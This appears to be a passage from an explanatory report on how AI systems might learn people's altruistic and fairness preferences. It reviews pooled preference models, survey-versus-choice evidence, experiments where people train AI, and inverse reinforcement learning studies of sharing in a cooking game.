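| Option | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
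|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ten | 1 | 3 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Five each | 2 | 1 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Keep four, give six | 3 | 2 | 20% | 0 |

The even split now has the highest score, so a system that maximizes the score will always split the money evenly. Nobody's preferences have changed and the new option is nobody's favourite, but the even split comes out ahead because everyone prefers it to giving away six dollars. How generous a pooled model seems can therefore depend on which options its designers included in the comparisons.

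The fitted scores also get the original choice wrong. They imply that 58 percent of people prefer the even split to keeping the money, but only 40 percent do.

More recently, researchers have studied how much people lose from this kind of pooling. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe two papers from 2025 in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Gölz and colleagues measured how far training methods can fall short of the largest possible total welfare. Shirali and colleagues showed that pooled training differs from averaging people's choice probabilities by a term that depends on how much their preferences vary.

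Part of the loss comes from ignoring how strongly people feel. Suppose 70 percent of people slightly prefer an unequal division to an equal one, with a utility gap of 1, and 30 percent strongly prefer the equal one, with a gap of 4. At a temperature of 1, the majority choose the unequal division 73 percent of the time, and the minority choose the equal one 98 percent of the time. The unequal division wins about 52 percent of all comparisons, so the pooled model gives it the higher score, even though the equal division's average utility is higher by 0.5. The minority already choose the equal division nearly every time, so feeling even more strongly would barely change the result.

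### What it costs to model the differences

The most direct remedy is to fit separate weights for each person. This takes a lot of data, and even 117 choices each weren't enough for the 14 students that Bruhin and colleagues dropped. Individual estimates also pick up noise, which may be why they hardly improved the predictions. And they can't be used for someone who hasn't made any choices yet.

A mixture of types needs fewer parameters and can make a rough first guess about a newcomer from how common each type is. But it still needs several choices from each person and a record of who made them. The modeller also has to decide how many types there are, and Bruhin and colleagues note that there is no single best way to do this. Their models with two and four types changed significantly between the sessions. Even with three types, about a quarter of the students changed type within three months,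 so a system that never updated a person's type would misjudge some of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a third approach, which estimates a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. Designers can take a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about the option. This can work even when the comparisons are anonymous, if there are enough options. In the three-option example, keeping the ten dollars wins 60 percent of the time against each of the other two options, even though everyone agrees on which of those two is better. A single person with softmax noise wouldn't produce that pattern. But the range doesn't show who prefers what, so it can't predict a particular person's choice. It also can't distinguish disagreement from noise if the data contain only one pair of options.

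These remedies describe the disagreement but don't settle what a system should do about it. The system can use one person's weights if a decision affects only that person, but not if it is dividing money between people with different views.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study this problem by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. To maximize total welfare, a system should average people's weights and always choose the option that scores best under that average. This accounts for how strongly people feel, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate. A random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants, removes that reason, because lying can only make the result worse for the person picked. The researchers also derive rules that maximize total welfare while limiting how much any person or group can lose.

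They show that ordinary pooled training can act like a random dictatorship on average, if people's choices contain no noise and each person's share of the answers is the same for every question. In the 60/40 example, a system that chose each option with the probability the model gives it would split the money 40 percent of the time, as if it had obeyed a random member of the population. If the system always chose the option the model scores higher, it would never split the money.

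Averaging people's weights is also difficult because it requires separating preferences from noise. Someone who cares only slightly about fairness but always chooses consistently can appear to care more than someone who cares deeply but is easily distracted. In the 60/40 example everyone is perfectly consistent, so a larger utility gap always fits each person's choices better, and no finite estimate is best. The modeller has to cap the estimates, and the cap then determines how strongly each person seems to feel, regardless of what they chose.

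## When people's words and choices disagree, which should a model learn from?

When choices don't show how strongly people feel about fairness, a modeller can ask them how much of ten dollars they would give to a stranger, or how generous they think they are. Such questions cost almost nothing and can cover situations that no experimenter could arrange, but people's answers often differ from what they do.

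### Unpaid games and survey questions

The simplest comparison is between a dictator game played for real money and one played for imaginary money. Forsythe and colleagues ran both, and dictators gave more when the money was imaginary. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) found the same difference among online workers, even though the real stake was only a dollar.

In an unpaid dictator game, the dictator's answer doesn't change anyone's payoff, so a formula that contains only payoffs can't predict it. Her answer depends on how seriously she imagines the situation and on what she wants to believe, or wants others to believe, about herself.

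Exaggeration wouldn't matter much if everyone exaggerated to the same degree. If each person said she would give twice what she really would, the survey average would be wrong, but the ranking of people would be right, and a modeller who knew this could halve every answer. It is a bigger problem if the people who say they are generous are often not the people who give.

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *The Preference Survey Module*, tested this with 409 University of Bonn students, who came to the laboratory twice, a week apart. In one session, they played a dictator game in which they decided how much real money to donate to a charity. In the other, they answered survey questions about altruism. The researchers separated the sessions so that students would be less tempted to make their answers match their choices. About half of the students took the survey first.

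The researchers tried roughly 30 survey questions for each of six preferences, including altruism, trust and willingness to take risks, to find the combination that best predicted the paid choices. For altruism, they chose two questions. One asks how much of a 1,000-euro lottery win the person would donate to charity. The other asks the person to rate their willingness to share with others without expecting anything in return.

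| Predictor of the paid donation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Imagined donation from 1,000 euros | 0.39 |
| Self-rated willingness to share | 0.38 |
| Both questions together | 0.42 |
| The same paid choice, made a week earlier or later | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.42 means that the two survey questions explain about 18 percent of the variation in donations (0.42²). That share is low, but the questions predicted a person's donation about as well as another real donation by the same person did. The last row shows this for 44 people who made the paid choices twice.

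A survey could exceed the correlation in the last row, though Falk and colleagues treat it as the highest a survey could be expected to reach. Both donations are noisy measures of how generous the person usually is. If a single choice correlates with its own repeat at 0.42, a perfect measure of the person's usual generosity would correlate with that choice at √0.42, or about 0.65. Their results on trust fit this, since the survey questions correlated with paid choices at 0.67, while repeating the paid choices gave only 0.60.

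The two figures of 0.42 aren't equally reliable either. With only 44 people, the true retest correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.64. The survey's figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose and weighted the altruism questions using the same students' donations. They had a second sample of 80 students to check some of the other preferences, but those students had not played the charity game.

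The validation study is fairly good evidence that words can rank people's altruism about as well as one paid choice can, but it is also evidence that one paid choice is a bad measure of altruism.

*The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2015) describes the Global Preference Survey, which put a shorter version of the same questions to about 80,000 people in 76 countries, far more than anyone could bring into a laboratory. Falk and colleagues see no particular reason why the link between answers and choices should be different outside a student sample. But even if the link holds within every country, comparisons between countries could be wrong. In a country where modesty is the custom, everyone might rate their own generosity two points lower. The correlation within the country would stay the same, but the population would look less altruistic than it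 is. This matters because the self-rating had almost twice the weight of the imagined donation in the validation study.

### Laboratory choices and conduct outside

Falk and colleagues judged what people said by how well it predicted their choices in paid games, which assumes that those choices are the better record of people's preferences. But the choices may have little to do with how the same people treat others outside the laboratory.

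Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, brought people in on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about how often they had done 20 kinds of helpful things, such as carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games for real money, including dictator, ultimatum and trust games. On the third, they did an unrelated task, and on their way out each participant ran into one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone.

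The games didn't explain the participants' behaviour in any of the staged situations to a significant extent, nor did they explain what people said they had done in the past. This result gives little support to revealed preference, since it doesn't show that the games were right and the questionnaire wrong.

*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) also combines the results of earlier studies that compared games with behaviour outside the laboratory. The average correlation was 0.14, which means that behaviour in the games explained about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour outside the laboratory. Only 39.7 percent of the correlations were statistically significant. Even these figures may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write up and publish a correlation than the lack of one.

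Part of the problem is noise. Whether someone stops to help a stranger on a particular afternoon depends on whether she is late, whether she has change in her pocket and whether she noticed him at all. Psychologists call the correlation between a measure and its own repeat its reliability, and they use a standard formula for how noise weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

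Suppose a paid game and a real act of kindness each have a reliability of 0.42, the figure from Bonn. An observed correlation of 0.14 then implies a true correlation of about 0.33 (0.14/0.42) between people's usual generosity in the two settings. If the game's reliability stays at 0.42 but the act of kindness has a reliability of only 0.1, the true correlation is about 0.68. So an observed correlation of 0.14 could reflect a weak connection or a fairly strong one, depending on how erratic everyday kindness is.

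Averaging more observations reduces noise. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. A single game predicted a single act badly, but the correlation rose substantially as the researchers averaged over more games and acts. The formula predicts this rise. If one choice has a reliability of 0.42, the average of seven has a reliability of about 0.84.

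The situation matters as well as noise. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) found that a dictator game predicts behaviour outside the lab much better if it includes features of the outside situation. This fits the dictator experiments with earned money and the option to take, which suggest that people apply different rules in different situations.

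The two findings are reasons to collect different data. More choices per person reduce the noise, but even a thousand choices in an abstract game leave out whatever the real situation adds. For a model that will predict donations at a checkout, a few dozen choices made there may be more useful.

### When people know that a machine is learning

In most experiments, a choice affects only the payoffs. If people know that a machine will learn from their choices, they may also treat those choices as instructions, and choose what they want the machine to do rather than what they'd otherwise do themselves.

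Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. In their first experiment, 213 people recruited online responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 were not told about any training.

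The people who thought they were training an AI turned down more unfair offers, which the researchers defined as three dollars or less. They accepted fair offers about as often as the control group did. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

People who would face the AI later may have turned down low offers selfishly, to teach it to make them generous ones. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other people would face. The table gives the approximate size of the effect, calculated from the published test statistics.

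| Who would face the AI later | People in the training group | Fall in acceptance of unfair offers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 110 | 0.36 |
| The participant (second experiment) | 127 | 0.62 |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 | 0.69 |

People training an AI for others turned down unfair offers at about the same rate as people training one for themselves. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people are willing to pay to make an AI fair, even when they gain nothing from it.

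However, the payment was tiny. The experimenters paid each participant only 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down a three-dollar offer cost at most 15 cents. If every offer came up equally often, a participant who refused all the unfair ones gave up about five cents on average. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake.

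They also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. A participant might have thought it would copy her sense of fairness or look for the lowest offer she'd accept. In the second case, she could turn down low offers to get better ones for whoever comes next.

The effect seems to outlast the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who had trained an AI kept refusing unfair offers more often when they played again later, even though the researchers had told them that no AI would learn from their responses. The researchers interpret this as a habit. If they are right, collecting the data changed the preferences, or at least the behaviour, that the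 data were supposed to record.

Kool, one of the researchers, suggested in the university's account that the participants might not have been thinking about the future, and that the talk of training had brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* In three more experiments, participants trained an AI that would respond to offers, and some of them would make offers to it later. Those who would make offers later had selfish reasons to accept low ones, since they would get the money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from them in the next session. They refused unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following intuition or a norm rather than calculating what the training would bring them.

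### Training a machine that decides for others

The dictator game is a cleaner test than the ultimatum game of whether people become kinder when a machine is learning from them, because a dictator has nobody to punish. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses a low offer may want to punish the person who made it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports an experiment in which 161 dictators, mostly students in Frankfurt, each made 30 choices between two ways to divide money with a receiver. Both players had first done the same tedious task to earn their starting points. An algorithm learned from the dictator's 30 choices and made a 31st on her behalf. The experimenters paid out one of her own choices and the algorithm's choice, so the algorithm's choice mattered as much to her earnings as her 30 choices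 together.

The groups differed in whom else the algorithm affected:

- In the baseline group, the algorithm decided only for the current dictator and receiver.
- In the "externality" group, the dictator's choices also helped train the algorithm for a later pair of participants.
- In the "offspring" group, the dictator also earned half of what the algorithm gave the later dictator.
- In the "offspring switch" group, she had a 50 percent chance of earning half of the later *receiver's* payoff instead.
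- In the "switch" group there was no later pair, but the algorithm's payoffs for the current dictator and receiver had a 50 percent chance of trading places.

The researchers fitted a utility function that gives the receiver's payoff a weight of *v* and the dictator's own payoff a weight of 1 − *v*, with separate values of *v* for when the dictator is ahead and when she is behind. In the table, a selfish choice is one in which the dictator took more money and left the receiver with less.

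| Group | Dictators | Selfish choices | *v* when ahead | *v* when behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 66% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Externality | 34 | 68% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Offspring | 30 | 73% | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Offspring switch | 31 | 48% | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Switch | 32 | 58% | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Telling dictators that their choices would affect strangers in the future made no significant difference. They became much less selfish only when they might end up in the receiver's position themselves.

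Some of that is self-interest. In the switch group, a purely selfish dictator can expect her own payoff *x* from her own choice, and an even chance of *x* or the receiver's payoff *y* from the algorithm's. If she assumes the algorithm's future choice will resemble her current one, her expected payoff is *x* + (*x* + *y*)/2, or 1.5*x* + 0.5*y*. She therefore acts as if *v* were 0.25, which is equivalent to a *w* of one third in the simple altruism formula. A modeller who didn't know about the possible swap would wrongly conclude that she values each dollar the receiver gets as much as 33 cents for herself.

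Self-interest predicts a smaller effect in the offspring switch group, with a *v* of only 0.1 by the same calculation, because less of the dictator's money depends on the swap. But *v* was higher than in the offspring group, by 0.16 when dictators were ahead and by 0.29 when they were behind. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about their future position made dictators think more like people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. This explanation is tentative because each group had about 30 dictators. The difference between the offspring and offspring switch groups remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but most of the differences between the two switch groups did not.

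Differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Treiman and colleagues, whose participants acted differently even when only other people would face the AI. All of the dictators in Frankfurt, including those in the baseline group, knew that an algorithm was learning from them, so the experiment can't show whether training an algorithm in itself makes people more generous. The amounts of money also differed, with selfish choices worth euros in Frankfurt and fairness costing a few cents in the ultimatum experiments.

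Reward models for chatbots have the same gap in their evidence. The people who compare answers for AI companies know that they are training a machine, and there is rarely a matching group that judges the same answers without knowing this. That may be fine if the company wants the chatbot to behave as people think a chatbot should, because it can treat the comparisons as instructions. But if the company wants to predict which offers people will accept from a landlord or an employer, the comparisons may mislead it, because they come from people who were trying to teach a machine how to behave.

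### What a choice can hide

Economists usually prefer choices to words because it is expensive for people to misrepresent what they want when spending their own money. The argument is strongest when the stakes are real, the chooser understands her options and nothing else depends on the choice. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) list five conditions under which choices are likely to depart from a person's real interests: she chooses passively, the options are complex, she has little experience with them, someone is marketing to her, or the benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

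Giving often meets several of these conditions. Suppose an employer deducts five dollars a month for charity unless employees opt out, and 80 percent never do. A model fitted to the payroll data would estimate a good deal of altruism. If the employer made the deduction opt-in and only 20 percent signed up, a model fitted to the new data would estimate very little, even if the employees cared about others as much as before.

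The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Rational Fools* (1977). Even a well-informed, deliberate choice may not show what makes the chooser better off. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about someone's torture makes you feel sick, your wish to stop it comes from sympathy, and you will feel better when it stops. If it doesn't affect how you feel but you think it's wrong and are ready to act to stop it, your motive is commitment. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves her worse off than another available one.

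In Sen's illustration, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

The first boy is annoyed because he would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, not because he likes small apples or enjoys seeing someone else eat a large one. An assistant that had watched him choose would correctly predict that he takes the small apple. If its job were to please people by handing out fruit, it would give him the small apple every time. Asking him what he would choose wouldn't help, because he'd truthfully give the same answer. The assistant would have to ask which apple he would rather end up with.

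One advantage of words is that a person can say separately what she wants, what she would do, what she thinks is right and why, whereas her choice between two apples shows only which one she took. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen thought it odd to treat behaviour as the only evidence of people's preferences when people can talk.

What people say can also be misleading. A person describing her ideals may describe who she would like to be, or who she thinks the interviewer would like. She may also not know how she would act. Most people have never had to decide how much of a 1,000-euro lottery win to give away, and when asked, they have perhaps half a minute to guess.

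### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

When a person says she would share money and then keeps it, her words may have been insincere or her choice may have been a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that observing more of her behaviour can't on its own determine which explanation is right.

Their argument treats behaviour as the product of two things, what a person wants and how she turns her wants into actions. They call the first a reward function and the second a planner. An observer sees only the behaviour. Take a woman who keeps the money in every dictator game she plays. At least three explanations fit:

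- She wants money and plans perfectly.
- She wants to *lose* money, and always picks the option that is worst by her own standards.
- She wants nothing in particular, and keeping the money is just what she does.

All three predict the same choices in every game, so observing more games can't distinguish them. Rawat and Rust make a similar point about rewards alone, using an example of rewards that fit perfectly but mean nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the problem to a person whose rationality is also unknown.

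Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simplicity doesn't rule out the second and third explanations, even though the usual reply is that they are absurd and a sensible method would pick the simplest one. A complete description of what a person does already contains everything needed to write down a degenerate explanation, such as "she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds", so that explanation is barely longer than the description itself. The explanation we would think is true, with all her real wishes and particular biases, is likely to be longer. A method that looks for the shortest explanation would therefore tend to choose a wrong one.

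People still infer each other's preferences all the time, because they take certain things for granted, such as that someone who swears after missing a train wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such assumptions have to come from outside the data. The economists' formulas contain them too. Under the softmax choice rule, for example, people make large mistakes less often than small ones, which rules out the woman who always picks the worst option.

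Adding what people say to the data doesn't by itself get around the argument, because speaking is also behaviour. A habitual liar and an honest person with opposite wishes can say the same things. Words help if the modeller assumes that people mostly mean what they say, at least on certain subjects and when they have no reason to lie. That assumption is reasonable for most people's taste in drinks, but less so for their generosity.

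### What combining the two can repair

A modeller who has both people's survey answers and their actual choices can correct some errors that she couldn't correct with either alone. Uniform exaggeration is the easiest to correct. If 10,000 people answer a survey about giving, and 500 of them also make choices with real money, she can measure how much those 500 overstate their gifts. If they resemble the rest, she can then scale down everyone else's answers.

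Such a correction works much better for groups than for individuals. With the Bonn correlation of 0.42, someone whose survey score is one standard deviation above average should give about 0.42 standard deviations more than average, but the uncertainty about her gift is still about 91 percent of what it would be without her survey answers. Over thousands of people the errors mostly cancel, so a charity could use the survey to forecast its total income.

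The modeller can also allow for different amounts of noise in people's words and choices. Transport researchers have done this since at least Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), who fitted people's actual travel choices together with what they said they would do. In the softmax formula, both kinds of data share the same weights, but each has its own temperature. If people answer surveys carelessly, the survey's fitted temperature will be higher and its answers will affect the weights less.

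This works only if words and choices differ in how noisy they are. Suppose a woman answers the report's two opening questions many times, first with imaginary money and then with real money.

| | Keeps $2 rather than give $2 | Keeps $2 rather than give $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money | 50% | 27% |
| Real money | 73% | 50% |

With imaginary money, she is indifferent when giving someone a dollar costs her a dollar, so her *w* is 1. With real money, she is indifferent when giving someone four dollars costs her two, so her *w* is one half. No single *w* fits both records, and temperature can't explain the difference, because at any temperature she picks each option half the time only if she values them equally.

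The modeller could describe both records perfectly by fitting a separate *w* to each, but she would then have to decide which *w* an AI system should use when it divides money for this woman. The system should follow the woman's words if her less generous choices were lapses, and her choices if her words were flattery. If she is committed to generosity in Sen's sense but finds it hard to live up to, both figures are accurate, with one measuring her commitment and the other her behaviour. No amount of extra data of the same two kinds would show which of these explanations is true.

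Even when people's words and choices agree, both may misrepresent how generous they are. A woman who likes to look generous may exaggerate in a survey and also give more in a laboratory where an experimenter can see her. Some of the correlation of 0.42 in Bonn may therefore come from differences in how much students cared about their image. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the survey answers with gifts that nobody could trace.

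The modeller can choose the record that suits the task. To forecast what people will do, she should use choices from a setting as close as possible to the one she is forecasting, because the forecast needs to account for people's lapses as well as their principles. If she wants to know what people would accept as a fair rule for everyone, their judgements are probably better evidence than how much they keep for themselves when they get the chance. The hardest case is a system that handles a user's own money on their behalf. It could show the user that they said they would give five dollars and then gave one, and ask which they want it to follow. The answer would still be a statement rather than a choice, but the user would give it after seeing both records.

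## Can a machine recover altruism by watching people act?

In a dictator game, the modeller knows exactly what each option pays each player. Someone watching a cook pass an onion to a colleague sees only movements, and has to work out what the cook was trying to achieve and for whom. Two recent studies used inverse reinforcement learning to look for altruism in this kind of behaviour. One used data from people playing a video game, and the other used data from simulated players whose motives the researchers had set.

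### Learning from a cooking game

For *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues recruited 300 Americans online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs cook and deliver onion soup. Each chef had a separate kitchen and score, and earned ten points per soup in a 60-second round.

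The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had a much longer walk. The participant could leave an onion for the other chef on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this took time away from her own soup. The other chef was a bot that called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. According to the University of Washington, where the researchers did the work, participants didn't know it was a bot.

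In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. Earlier work on the two groups had led the researchers to expect a difference in this direction. But individuals varied a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28, larger than the averages.

Men also shared more than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Men made up 48 percent of the Latino participants but 22 percent of the White ones. The cultural difference remained significant when the researchers controlled for gender, but the AI learned from each group's behaviour without this adjustment. Part of the cultural difference it learned may therefore be a difference between men and women.

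The researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings to train the AI. Each starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when she puts it in her own pot or on the bridge. 16 percent end at the bridge. The researchers trained one reward function on the Latino participants' recordings and one on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained two more, one on behaviour that always ended in sharing and one on behaviour that never did.

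Each reward function was a small neural network that turned 18 numbers describing the game into a score. The numbers included the chef's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef was holding an onion. Training repeated three steps:

1. An artificial chef learned to collect as much of the current reward as possible.
2. The program compared how often the artificial chef and the human players reached each situation in the game.
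3. It raised the reward for situations that people reached more often, and lowered it for those they reached less often.

### The sharing ratio

Oliveira and colleagues summarized each reward function with a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing an onion / average reward per step when cooking with it

They rescaled the rewards to run from zero to one, then divided the average reward for a step on the way to the bridge by the average reward for a step on the way to the pot. For example, averages of 0.3 and 0.6 give a ratio of one half. The Latino function had a higher ratio than the White one, and both fell between the two comparison functions.

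The ratio compares learned rewards, not numbers of onions. It doesn't measure altruism alone, because some things, such as holding an onion, earn a reward on both routes. Even the reward function trained on chefs who never shared has a ratio above zero.

The researchers then rearranged the kitchen in six ways. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new layouts, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. Without further training, the Latino function had the higher sharing ratio in all six, so the difference between the functions doesn't depend on one floor plan. The participants played only in the original kitchen, so it is less clear whether people would have behaved this way.

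### Altruism, fairness or both

The chef who needed help also had the worse kitchen. An altruist would share with her, but so would someone who disliked being ahead on points or thought both chefs should have an equal chance. A participant might also have shared because the chef kept asking. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the game involves fairness as well as altruism, and suggest that the learned rewards may capture some of that fairness.

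Their reward functions couldn't have separated these motives, though. None of the 18 numbers records either chef's score or how far the other chef has to walk. If participants shared because they were ahead, the function could only represent this as a fixed reward for helping, so it would predict just as much sharing with a chef who was winning. To tell the motives apart, the researchers would have to give the other chef the shorter walk in some rounds and add the scores to the inputs.

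Later rounds suggest another motive. In round two, the participants swapped sides, and half of them got help from the bot. Those who had received help shared significantly more in round three, while the rest shared about as much as before. Everyone had experienced the long walk, so the disadvantage alone wasn't enough to make people more generous. The effect looks more like reciprocity, or learning a norm, than a fixed concern for the other chef. The AI learned only from round one, so its training data didn't include this change.

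The participants also had no money at stake, because the researchers paid them about two dollars however many soups they delivered. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if sharing cost people money.

### From onions to money

In the most ambitious test, the trained AI agents faced a different task. The AI agent started with five units of money and another agent with two. Both paid one or two units in expenses at every step and received occasional salaries, but the AI agent's salary was always larger. At each step, the AI agent could keep its money or donate one unit.

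The learned reward functions had no input for money, so the researchers matched the features by hand. They treated "onions in pot" as "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource", and carried over the learned values.

| Agent trained on | Reward when it has money | Reward when the other agent has money |
|---|---|---|
| Chefs who never shared | 1 | 0 |
| White participants | 1 | 0.08 |
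| Latino participants | 1 | 0.27 |
| Chefs who always shared | 1 | 1 |

They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often than the one trained on White participants.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a donated unit keeps the other agent from being broke for one step, which is worth 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent. If the donation later leaves the donor broke for a step, the donor loses the reward of 1 for having money and receives a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. Donating is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is below 0.27/2, or 13.5 percent. For the White-trained agent, the limit is 4 percent.

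The agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The reward depends only on whether each agent's balance is above zero, not on how the two balances compare, even though moving money from the richer agent to the poorer one looks like a concern for fairness.

Once the researchers had decided which features matched, the order of the agents was almost inevitable. The task shows that a reward learned in one setting can guide behaviour in another if someone supplies the connection between them. Here the researchers supplied it, so they did a large part of the generalizing for the AI.

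### Why the same actions fit many rewards

As in one-shot games, a learned value such as 0.27 may be only one of many that fit the same behaviour. Sequences of actions add another ambiguity, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, a paper on reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help a machine learn faster.

Suppose a chef gets a five-point bonus for stepping onto the bridge square and loses five points for stepping off it. The gain and loss cancel out, so her best route doesn't change. An observer who sees only her route can't tell whether the bonus exists.

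The general version gives every state of the game an arbitrary number, φ, called its potential. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is:

γφ(next state) − φ(current state)

Gamma (γ) is the discount factor, which measures how much a reward one step later is worth now. If γ is 0.9 and the bridge has a potential of 5, the chef gains 4.5 when she arrives and loses 5 when she leaves a step later. That loss is worth 4.5 when she arrives, so the two cancel. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every environment.

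The ambiguity becomes a problem when the kitchen changes, because the extra rewards may no longer cancel. For example, a learned reward for walking left might cancel in a kitchen with the bridge on the left but not in one with it on the right.

Observing people in several environments may help identify the reward they are acting on. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that observing behavior in a single fixed environment can't identify the true reward, but that an observer who can choose several environments can recover it as fully as theory allows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) finds that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Oliveira and colleagues trained their reward functions on only one kitchen, so they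 did not have this variation.

### Adding an altruism weight

When several people act together, an observer has to infer what each person wants for herself and how much she cares about the others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent this reward:

total reward = own reward + λ × (average own reward of the other agents)

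Lambda (λ) is the altruism weight, and an agent with a negative λ wants the others to do badly. With two agents, this is the simple altruism formula *x* + *wy*, with rewards in place of money.

Suppose Ana often passes onions to Ben, who cooks them. Here are two explanations:

- Passing an onion is worth 1 to Ana, and she doesn't care about Ben.
- Ana gets nothing from passing onions herself, but Ben gets 2 from cooking and her λ is one half.

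Passing an onion is worth 1 to Ana in both cases, so she behaves the same way, and an observer couldn't tell the cases apart by watching her with Ben for longer. Reward shaping adds to the ambiguity. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that one group's behaviour doesn't determine the agents' own rewards, even when the observer knows every λ.

Now Ana works with Cleo, who gets nothing from cooking. Ana will keep passing onions if she simply likes doing it, but she'll stop if she did it for Ben's sake.

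The observer also has to know how much Ben likes cooking. If cooking were worth only 1 to Ben, Ana's λ could be 1 instead of one half. Ben's own choices can rule this out, because under the softmax choice rule a person chooses more consistently when more is at stake. But Ben may be cooking partly for Ana's sake, so the observer should watch him with someone else too.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees every agent in two sufficiently different groups can identify each λ exactly and each agent's own rewards up to a constant. This takes only one more agent than the game has places. In a two-player game, for example, Ana, Ben and Cleo can form three pairs, with each of them in two.

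"Sufficiently different" means that a matrix built from the other players' behaviour has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states in the game. The observer doesn't know the agent's future prospects in each state, so two groups give 2|S| unknown values, and this rank leaves only a constant undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rank condition for experts who share a reward but act in different environments. In the new result, the different partners provide the different environments, so watching Ana with both Ben and Cleo would add nothing if the two always behaved identically.

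The theorem seems to need at least one exception, for the case where every agent has a λ of exactly −1. An observer could then add the same bonus to everyone's own reward in some states without changing anyone's total, because each agent's bonus cancels against the average bonus of the others. Changing the agents' partners would not reveal the bonus. An exact −1 for everyone sounds unlikely, but it describes a purely competitive game.

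The theorem also assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, treat all partners with the same λ, and respond to one another using the softmax rule with a known amount of noise. These assumptions are more plausible for colleagues than for strangers in a dictator game.

### Tests with simulated players

Villin and Dimitrakakis generated all their demonstrations from simulated players who followed the softmax rule. This let them compare the inferred motives with the true ones, which isn't possible with people. It also made the task easier, because people's mistakes are hard to separate from their preferences.

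In the main test, four agents took turns playing randomly generated three-player games. The researchers' preferred method first estimates how each group behaves, then looks for rewards that would make this behaviour close to each player's best noisy response. A slower method fits the rewards directly to the actions. The table shows errors in the estimated λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

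| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Two existing methods | not tested | 0.855 and 3.313 |

All the methods had the same total amount of data, so the preferred method improved because its data came from more varied groups. The direct method did almost as well with one group, which suggests that a formal ambiguity doesn't always prevent a good estimate, but it was less reliable in four-player games.

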